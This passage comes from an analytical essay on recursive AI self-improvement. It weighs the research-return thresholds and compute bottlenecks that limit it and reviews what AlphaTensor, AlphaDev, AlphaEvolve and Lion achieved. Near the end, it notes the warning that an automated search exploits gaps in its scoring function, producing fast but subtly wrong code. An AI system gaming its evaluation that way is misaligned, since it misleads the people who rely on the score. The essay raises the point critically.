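Gaining one point requires algorithms that are about 15 percent better, so each point must increase research effort by at least 15 percent to keep progress from slowing.

The best available estimate is about 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic published the result in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, and spread the fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

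$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

The three factors then multiply to about 0.56. For the product to reach 1 over the same 16 points, research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold.

Even the 9 percent is probably too high. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. It also applies to tasks that people do, but research needs computation for experiments too. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 percent a point. The survey and the 16 points also refer to different models, so the calculation is rough even if the engineers were right.

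However, 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models were almost useless to researchers. In tests of research decisions, Mythos Preview made a better choice than people 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. If the benefit per point had risen steadily from zero over the 16 points, and the fourfold gain were real, the last point would have added about 17 percent, which is already above the threshold.

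The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and estimates of that vary widely. If research effort triples every year, then:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research effort each point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.7 | 21% |
| 3 times (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times (Anson Ho's estimate for Epoch AI) | 2.1 | 7% |

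With the tenfold estimate, 9 percent would be enough. The threshold could also be higher than 15 percent, because the return of 1 comes from the same shortcut that made the chess return almost three times too high. An error of that size would raise the threshold to about 45 percent. The calibration suggests that feedback was too weak over 2025 and early 2026, but it can't rule out that feedback has since become strong enough. Even then, the result might be only a growth spurt.

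### Narrow and broad capabilities

The calibration uses a single index for everything that AI can do, but the feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities useful in the wider economy. An AI system could become far better at optimising training code without becoming much better at running a business or treating patients.

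Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while broad capabilities did not. Suppose the total feedback on A has a strength of 1.2, so its growth speeds up. Suppose also that each 1 percent rise in A makes broad capabilities 0.3 percent less responsive to further rises, perhaps because the data needed for practical skills are scarce. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, so they keep improving but at a slowing rate.

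Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. They expect it in work where a computer can quickly check the result, such as programming and mathematics. That acceleration alone would have large effects outside AI research, and it could also spread to other kinds of work. For example, a narrow system optimizing benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while people use it.

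### Can a million AI researchers work at once?

Jones's formula allows for wasted effort when many people work at the same time, but it also implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test changes in order. AI research has similar limits. Each training step depends on the one before, and researchers who do not coordinate will repeat each other's work.

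Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. Better tools raise the limit. For instance, Anthropic's agent teams coordinate many AI agents on one project. If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the earlier condition still holds. If it rises more slowly, progress may accelerate less or not at all.

In the earlier example with b = 1 and m = 1.2, each doubling of A takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the number of AI researchers doubles whenever A does, but the number that can usefully work at once rises only 1.87-fold, each doubling takes 0.95 times as long as the last. If the usable number rises only 1.74-fold, each doubling takes 1.03 times as long, so progress slows down despite a return of 1.2. With such a limit on parallel work, a return above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration on fixed inputs, though a return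 below 1 still rules it out.

Nobody has measured how quickly this limit rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Copies of an AI model are easy to coordinate because they can start with the same knowledge and share their notes instantly, so automation may cause a sharp one-time rise in the limit. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

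Labs can also shorten the steps that must happen in order. In Forethought's example, a two-month training run becomes 30 times as efficient. The lab could then finish the next run in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Faster kernels also shorten runs.

Faster kernels and better learning methods differ more in how they affect AI researchers. A faster kernel lets a lab run more copies of the same AI researcher, or run each copy faster. A better learning method can also make each researcher more capable, such as at choosing experiments, which helps even when a project has no use for more copies.

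## Can learning algorithms keep improving if computation stops growing?

However good AI researchers become, they still need chips to test their ideas and use the ones that work. A lab whose computation has stopped growing could therefore get stuck in two ways. It might find better learning methods that help only in training runs larger than its chips can handle. Or it might never find better methods, because the search takes more experiments than it can run.

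### Methods that pay off only in large runs

Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme case in which a lab lacks the computation to use its own discoveries. Their formula is C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. If T stays at 10, C cannot exceed T², or 100, however much A rises. The feedback loop also weakens, because new discoveries no longer make the AI better at research.

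Real methods are not this extreme, but Gundlach and colleagues did find that most measured progress came from methods that help more in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less worrying explanation, which economists call directed technical change. Labs were increasing their computation every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that suit large runs. They had little reason to design a system that nobody had enough chips to run, and they could not have tested it. If computation stopped growing, researchers might learn to get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do.

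We can't tell from past data how far research would adapt if computation stopped growing, because computation grew throughout. In the experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, efficiency at a fixed scale of 10¹⁹ FLOP improved by a factor of 1.57 a year. But many of the people who found those improvements had growing budgets.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is more pessimistic. He and his team at the University of Chicago tested layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention on a model with 165 million parameters, and measured a combined gain of about 3.5. This figure presumably mixes gains in speed with gains in learning, since FlashAttention affects only speed. He credits perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain to methods that need a lot of computation, mainly the Transformer and its derivatives.

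Small tests can also miss a good method. Multi-query attention saves memory by having a model's attention heads share keys and values. Researchers tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

Forethought argues that scale dependence could count either for or against an acceleration on fixed chips. The case against is that past progress would have been slower without growing computation, so future progress would be too. The case in favour is that each increase in computation makes new methods useful that did not help in smaller runs. Nobody knows how much the next set of methods would add, and past progress is a poor guide. A software acceleration that began with runs of 10³² FLOP might find many methods that are out of reach at 10²⁷.

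Large runs would also make good methods easier to recognise. Forethought suggests that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly overlook that. On this view, a lab that stopped growing just after a big increase in computation might make fast progress at first, but would then slow down as it ran out of new methods that work at that scale.

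In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes two ways learning algorithms could keep improving without more computation. AI researchers could find methods that give large gains at the scale a lab already has, or many smaller improvements that work at any scale. He suspects both are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. Better data might be an easier route. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

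### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Finding a method takes both thought and experiments. A careful researcher may need fewer experiments, but someone must eventually train a model to see whether the idea works. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computation, a cost-minimising lab will use σ percent more computation per researcher.

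The elasticity matters a great deal if AI greatly increases the number of researchers while computation stays fixed. A standard formula for research effort, with equal weights on computation K and researchers L, is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

If K stays at 1 and L starts at 1, research effort grows as follows:

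| Elasticity σ | 2 times the researchers | 16 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 32 | None |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between computation and research labor is below 1, fixed computation limits total research effort, however many researchers are added. Algorithmic progress could then keep accelerating only if new ideas became easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

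They tried to estimate σ from the spending of four labs, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. They combined headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training computation, then fitted

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where K is research computation, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of computation. The result was 2.58. Computation had become much cheaper relative to wages, and labs had responded by spending a larger share of their money on it. This suggests that the two inputs replace each other easily.

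A second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided research computation by the computation used for training, which gives the number of full-size experiments a lab could run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Full-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper, yet labs spent a growing share of their money on them. This suggests that full-size experiments are essential, and that adding any number of researchers would achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

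The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates of σ. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how labs divide their computation, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. An estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much computation on experiments as on final training runs that year, although the two figures may define research differently. An error in the ratio would not affect σ if it were the same factor every year, but it could if it changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate of σ could be badly wrong because it assumes that the number of full-size experiments stays constant over time. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

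Even an elasticity of 1, which sets no ceiling, would weaken the feedback. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimates that computation contributes about two thirds of research effort and labour one third. If AI adds only labour, the return to research falls to a third of its usual value. This would reduce the paper's estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, below the threshold of 1.

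### What past discoveries cost

The experiments behind past discoveries give a more direct idea of how much computation a lab needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and records the combined peak rate of the chips that ran them.

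About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the computation that trained GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with only eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight much older chips. Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

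The two caps would have blocked different kinds of improvement. Nine innovations needed almost no FLOP, because most were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which a short test can check. Those nine pass any cap on FLOP, but fewer than half of the other 27 fit under the GPT-2 cap. Many of the nine still needed a lot of hardware. For example, one way of splitting a model over many chips took hardware equal to about 480 H100s to develop, although its experiments used few operations.

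Barnett's catalogue gives hardware figures for 23 innovations, nine of which used more hardware than eight H100s. All nine were ways to spread training over many chips, save memory or use eight-bit arithmetic. Better learning methods exceeded the limit on FLOP instead. DeepSeek's experiments with multi-token prediction took 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take eight H100s about 1.7 years at 40 percent utilisation.

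These figures understate how much computation the research used. They leave out unpublished failed experiments, and often the later work that showed a method still helped in large models. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests but not in large ones. But researchers with less computation would probably have used it more carefully.

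The computation needed to develop innovations is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number of FLOP, the requirement grew 2.53-fold a year. Suppose a lab can use 10²⁷ FLOP a year for experiments, and a typical innovation takes 10²⁴. It can run 1,000 such projects a year now, but only 24 a year after four more years of that growth. The trend may overstate how much computation innovations need, because researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether or not they need to.

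### Getting more research out of the same chips

A lab with a fixed number of chips can still increase the number of useful experiments it runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists several ways to do this: testing ideas in small models and extrapolating, designing better experiments, and stopping unpromising ones early. If a run using a thousandth of the computation reliably predicted the full-size result, a lab could test a thousand ideas with the computation needed for one full-size experiment.

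The same note argues that full-size experiments cannot be essential to algorithmic progress. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer full-size experiments than it could a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many methods that need scale to work. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues also weaken the argument, because progress can look steady when old methods are producing larger gains in larger runs.

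AI might improve how well experiments are chosen. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a lab's best. *TasteVal* (October 2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. The AI system decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes the code. The system has 40 hours of computation on one H100, which at 40 percent utilisation is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly more than the experiments in the Transformer paper used.

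Faster kernels let a lab run more experiments without requiring better judgment. Suppose a lab has 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year for research and its largest training run takes 10²⁵, so it can run three full-size experiments. Kernels that double throughput raise the budget to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same chips, enough for six experiments if the largest run stays the same size. If the largest run also doubles in size, the lab can still run only three.

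A better learning method has a similar effect, because the lab needs fewer FLOP to train each experimental model to a given level. Whitfill and Wu point out that this gain also cancels out if the lab makes its largest models correspondingly more capable. A faster kernel can help in both large and small runs, but some learning methods help only in large ones. The steeper method in the earlier example had a gain of 2.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 0.63 at 10¹⁹, so the smallest tests would need more computation with it.

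Throughput gains can therefore lead to better learning methods, even though they have a low ceiling themselves. In Jones's formula, suppose that faster kernels multiply research effort by s, once, and nothing else changes. Growth in learning efficiency speeds up, then falls back to its old rate as ideas get harder to find. By then, efficiency has improved by a factor of

$$s^{r}$$

where r is the return to research. A 2.5-fold speedup leads to a 1.9-fold improvement if r is 0.7, and a threefold improvement if r is 1.2. This assumes that the speedup applies to experiments as well as to the AI researchers. Better learning methods can then make further research cheaper, and new architectures give AI more kernels to optimise. Whether the process keeps accelerating still depends on the return to research, since the kernels supply only a limited push.

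This also weakens the case for a compute bottleneck. If better software doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments, research effort doubles at any elasticity in the table, and the return is no longer cut to a third. The bottleneck comes back if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because it finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible. It puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training computation within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 percent. Anson Ho gives about 15 percent for a similar amount of software progress. Both probabilities are judgments rather than results derived from measuring the bottleneck.

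### The missing experiment

Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how much research depends on computation by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. If teams with a tenth of the computation found nearly as much, computation for experiments would be a weak bottleneck. Without random assignment, the effect of computation would be hard to separate from that of skill, because the best researchers tend to work where the most chips are. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether methods developed in small runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from data.

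Nobody appears to have published the randomised experiment. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed a version that randomises both labour and computation among the data they would like labs to provide, and noted that it would be expensive. Researchers have partly tested the other proposals. Gundlach and colleagues compared methods at several scales, and the experiment on Patel's website separated data from training recipes, but both used small models. Few organisations have enough computation to test at the largest scale, which takes as much as a leading training run.

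The closest evidence comes from AI agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that agents that used more of their computing budget scored higher. When the agent and model stayed the same, the correlation was 0.55 over 312 runs. But the agents chose how much to use, and some may have continued because their search was already going well. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget completed their 40 experiments by choosing methods that needed less computation.

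Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions of the trial. A lab could use AI agents in place of human teams, or it could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. But a doubling may be too small to settle the question. In the table above, twice the researchers raise research effort about 1.4-fold at an elasticity of 0.7 and 1.5-fold at 2.58, a difference that a survey could easily miss. With 16 times the researchers, effort rises 2.7-fold and 6.8-fold, respectively. A lab can copy AI agents cheaply, so a trial with them would have a better chance of distinguishing the two elasticities.

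## What did AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve improve?

AlphaTensor (2022), AlphaDev (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) are Google DeepMind systems that search for better algorithms. Most of their discoveries make a known computation run faster. AlphaEvolve has also changed how some specialised models learn, but Google has not published a measured change of this kind in how its Gemini language models learn.

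### AlphaTensor and matrix multiplication

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. The top-right entry of the result, for instance, is normally a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method calculates it as

$$a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) + (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}$$

The two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, so the answer is the same. This entry still takes two multiplications, but the method saves multiplications overall by reusing each product in another entry. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so applying the method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7², or 49, multiplications instead of 64.

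*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a single-player game. A three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, records which products of entries go into the result. Each move picks a sum of entries from the first matrix, a sum from the second, and the places in the result where their product should go. The game subtracts that product's contribution from the table and ends when only zeros remain. Each move loses the player a point, so the highest score goes to the algorithm with the fewest multiplications. Any finished game gives a correct algorithm.

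AlphaTensor learned to play the game much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, with a neural network guiding a search. Most of the interesting positions offer more than a trillion moves. The team also trained it on five million artificial puzzles, which were easy to make by choosing the moves first and adding them up to get the starting table.

AlphaTensor cut the record for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 multiplications to 76. It also found a method for 4 × 4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, but this works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Neural networks use ordinary arithmetic, in which AlphaTensor did not get below 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices.

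Using fewer multiplications does not reduce running time proportionally, because these methods need more additions and may move more data. Fawzi and colleagues therefore ran a second search that also rewarded short running times on two chips, NVIDIA's V100 and Google's TPU v2, for matrices with 8,192 rows and columns. According to ActuIA, a French AI magazine, the resulting methods were 10 to 20 percent faster than the usual ones. If only multiplications took time, going from 64 to 49 would make a method 31 percent faster. Methods tuned for one chip also did less well on the other.

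A method like this is a throughput gain rather than a compute-efficiency gain. It reduces the number of operations, but the trained model would be the same apart from rounding. It also raises the utilisation ceiling slightly, because that ceiling assumes the standard number of operations. Using 49 multiplications instead of 64 would raise the ceiling by a factor of at most 1.3.

Fawzi and colleagues did not report using any of the methods to train a large model. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, called the results more theoretical than practical at that point. The team had also not optimised for numerical stability, which is how well a method avoids building up rounding errors. Stability matters for training, which increasingly uses numbers with few bits.

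### AlphaDev and sorting

*AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) describes a similar game for writing sorting routines. On each move, AlphaDev adds one assembly instruction, an elementary processor step such as copying a number or comparing two. The game then runs the unfinished routine on test lists and compares the output with the correctly sorted lists. For three items, the tests cover every possible order. AlphaDev earns rewards for correct output and for speed.

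AlphaDev's search concentrated on routines for sorting three to five items, because longer sorts call these routines many times. Its main discoveries each save a single instruction. In one place, the existing routine found the smallest of three numbers when the smallest of two was enough.

*AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms* gives timings for lists of whole numbers:

| Length of list | Old time (nanoseconds) | New time (nanoseconds) | Time saved |
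|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.43 | 1.96 | 64% |
| 5 | 6.79 | 1.98 | 71% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 262,144 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 1% |

These times are presumably per item, since no processor could sort 262,144 numbers in 61 nanoseconds. Mankowitz and Michi report a slightly larger gain of about 1.7 percent for lists of more than 250,000 items. The gain shrinks as lists get longer because a long sort spends little of its time in the short routines.

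AlphaDev's new sorting routines became part of LLVM's version of the standard C++ library, the first change to that part of its sorting code in over a decade. AlphaDev also found a hashing routine, used for looking up data, that was 30 percent faster on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. This routine became part of the open-source library Abseil.

*Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023), by a programmer who maintains a C library, describes AlphaDev as superoptimisation, the search for the best possible instructions for a fixed task. Researchers have worked on this since the 1980s. AlphaDev's gains are purely in throughput, because a sorted list has only one right answer. They probably do very little for AI training, which spends almost none of its time sorting short lists on ordinary processors.

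### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a game designed for one kind of problem, but AlphaEvolve can work on any program that a computer can score automatically. As *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes, an engineer first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any new version. AlphaEvolve then prompts a Gemini model with some earlier versions from a database and their scores, and the model proposes edits. The scoring function runs the edited program on quick tests first, and moves on to harder ones only if the results look promising. The new version and its score go into the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

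FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, typically needed millions of proposals from a language model to improve a function of 10 to 20 lines, and larger language models did not help. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines with thousands of proposals, and it does better with a stronger model. Improvements to Gemini therefore improve AlphaEvolve, which can then improve the training of the next Gemini.

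### What it did for Gemini

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write code, and it has already improved code used to train Gemini. This training involves multiplying matrices too large for a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel, the code that multiplies them on the chip, splits them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the tile size, and scored each candidate by how fast the kernel ran with it on real TPUs. The team used half of the matrix shapes for the search and the other half to test whether the rule also worked on new shapes.

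The rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Amdahl's law gives the share p of training time that the kernel must have taken:

$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad p \approx 0.053$$

If "23 percent faster" instead means that the kernel took 23 percent less time, p is 0.01/0.23, or 0.043. The kernel thus took roughly 4 to 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more. Training computation is growing fivefold a year, so a 1 percent saving equals a little over two days of growth.

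The saving in engineers' time was larger. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of several months of work. They call the gains so far moderate and say each cycle of the feedback loop takes months.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32 percent and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs by 15 percent. Both gains were for one model that Google runs at large scale on GPUs, so they speed up inference rather than training.

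### Data centres and chips

Google's data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has processors free, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for choosing a machine for each job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other goals:

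$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal. If the job would use half of a machine's processing power and half of its memory, the machine scores −3. If it would use 20 percent of the processing power and 80 percent of the memory, the machine scores −5.25, because plenty of processing power would be left with little memory to use alongside it. Google uses the rule throughout its data centres, and it recovers 0.7 percent of all their computing resources on average.

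AlphaEvolve made a small contribution to chip design. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, and Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently.

### The 48-multiplication result

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The launch announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), presented it as an improvement on Strassen's method, which uses 49 and was the best previously known "in this setting". However, Novikov and colleagues explain in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that those methods, unlike the new one, can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

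The original 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers even if the matrices contain only real ones. This would add more work than it saves, because a complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a separate paper has since given a version with rational coefficients, which avoids the problem. Still, going from 49 to 48 removes only 2 percent of the multiplications, and Google has not reported using the method in training.

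How AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications matters more for self-improvement. It rewrote a standard program that searches for such methods by gradual adjustment, the same way training adjusts a neural network. Over 15 rounds of edits, it changed the optimizer, the random starting values and the loss function, and added noise to help the program explore. These are all parts of a learning method. AlphaEvolve could test them by trial and error because each run took little compute and a computer could check the result exactly.

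### What Google has reported since

Many of the later results are also about speed or cost. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, found in two days instead of months, and a 20 percent cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one circuit in the next generation as counterintuitive but efficient. The review does not quantify that gain. Other researchers have used the system to speed up calculations on encrypted data, in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

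In November 2026 Google moved on to teams of Gemini 4 agents. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes using them to improve programs for quantum computers. A Japanese news report, らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), lists an 11.8-fold cut in the resources needed for a fusion calculation and a 290-fold speedup of a common subroutine among the results. These gains are far larger than 1 percent, but they don't speed up the training of language models, which doesn't run on quantum computers.

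Some of the newer results do change how a model learns. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), engineers at the payments company Klarna report that AlphaEvolve doubled the training throughput of one of their largest models and also improved the model. The search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and made deep changes to the architecture, so the result is more than a throughput gain. It is unclear how much more, because Klarna gives neither the number of FLOP nor the score that the old version would have reached with longer training.

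The advertising company WPP also used AlphaEvolve to redesign its models, which raised their prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percent, compared with about 1 percent from manual work. In a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid, AlphaEvolve raised the share of problems for which the network found a workable plan from 14 percent to over 88 percent. That could be a capability-ceiling gain, but Google DeepMind does not report whether more training would have helped the old network.

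All of these are specialised models with a clear test of success. For large language models, Google DeepMind mentions progress on "neural network building blocks" and on generating synthetic data, but gives no measurements. Novikov and colleagues also suggest training future Gemini models to match what AlphaEvolve achieves with the current ones. That would change how Gemini learns, but they describe it only as a natural next step.

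### Why automated search favours speed

A search like AlphaEvolve's has to score every candidate, and scoring a kernel costs far less than scoring a learning method. Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidates on the chips from the earlier worked example, at $2 per chip-hour:

| What it takes to score one candidate | Chip-hours per candidate | Cost of 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Running a kernel for 10 seconds | 0.003 | $6 |
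| A small training run | 100 | $200,000 |
| A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 690,000 | $1.4 billion |

Waiting time differs just as much. Edits often build on earlier ones, as in the 15 rounds that produced the 48-multiplication method. Fifteen tests in a row take two and a half minutes at 10 seconds each, but about two months at 100 hours each. A lab can shorten the wait by spreading each training run over many chips, but it cannot run the rounds at the same time.

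Speed is also easier to measure precisely than learning. When Fawzi and colleagues measured the speed of their matrix methods 200 times, the results varied by less than 0.4 percentage points. Training results depend on the random starting parameters, so a lab may need several runs to detect a small improvement in learning.

Another advantage of kernels is that their correct output is known. The rule for Gemini's tiles changed only how the kernel divided the work, so it could not make the multiplication wrong. For FlashAttention, the team compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. A learning method has no correct output to compare against, so developers have to rely on a test score, which is an indirect measure of the ability they want. InfoQ (2026) warns that an evolutionary search will exploit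 anything the scoring function fails to measure, for example by producing fast code with subtle errors. A search for learning methods could likewise find one that does well on the test but on little else.

### Is this only a matter of cost?

For small models, the limit is mostly cost, which a large company can already afford. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computation on each candidate. On the chips in the example, that is 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than three times the computation used for the experiments in the original Transformer paper. Klarna's result also shows that a company can search for changes to a model's architecture in a few weeks.

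A kernel that runs 23 percent faster in a ten-second test should be about that much faster throughout a three-month training run on the same chips, but a learning method that helps in a small run may not help in a large one. Cheaper computation would help less in finding learning methods for the largest models, because labs still won't be able to afford to test every candidate at full size as long as they spend most of their budgets on a few very large runs.

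A lab could instead eliminate candidates in stages, as AlphaEvolve already does with its quick tests. It might give 1,000 candidates 100 chip-hours each, then give the best ten 10,000 chip-hours each, and then give the winner a full run of 10²⁴ FLOP. This would cost about $1.8 million instead of $1.4 billion. But the first round would eliminate any method that helps only in large runs, such as the steeper one in the earlier example.

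## Has automated search found better ways for models to learn?

Several teams have used staged searches like this one to look for better learning methods. In one of the best-known searches, Chen, Liang and colleagues at Google looked for a better optimizer and found one they named Lion (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023).

### How Google found Lion

The search started from AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, written as a short program. It kept a pool of 1,000 programs. At each step it copied one of the better ones, made a random edit such as inserting or deleting a line, and replaced the oldest program in the pool with the result. It scored each program by using it to train a small model, which took under 20 minutes on one chip.

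Good optimizers are rare among possible programs. The best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW. Each run of the search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but most were equivalent to earlier ones, so it had to test only 20,000 to 30,000. All the runs together took about 3,000 chip-days on Google's TPU v2.

Many programs that did well on the small models did badly on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore retested the promising ones on tasks 10 times larger, then 100 times larger, and kept only those that still beat the baseline. Finally, they simplified the chosen program, partly by hand.

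For each parameter w, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient g, which is the slope of the loss, and a running average v of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \quad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \quad w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right)$$

Here η is the learning rate, λ (the weight decay) pulls parameters towards zero, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. Lion drops v and uses only the sign of a mixture of m and g:

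$$u = \text{sign}\big(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g\big), \quad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w), \quad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)g$$

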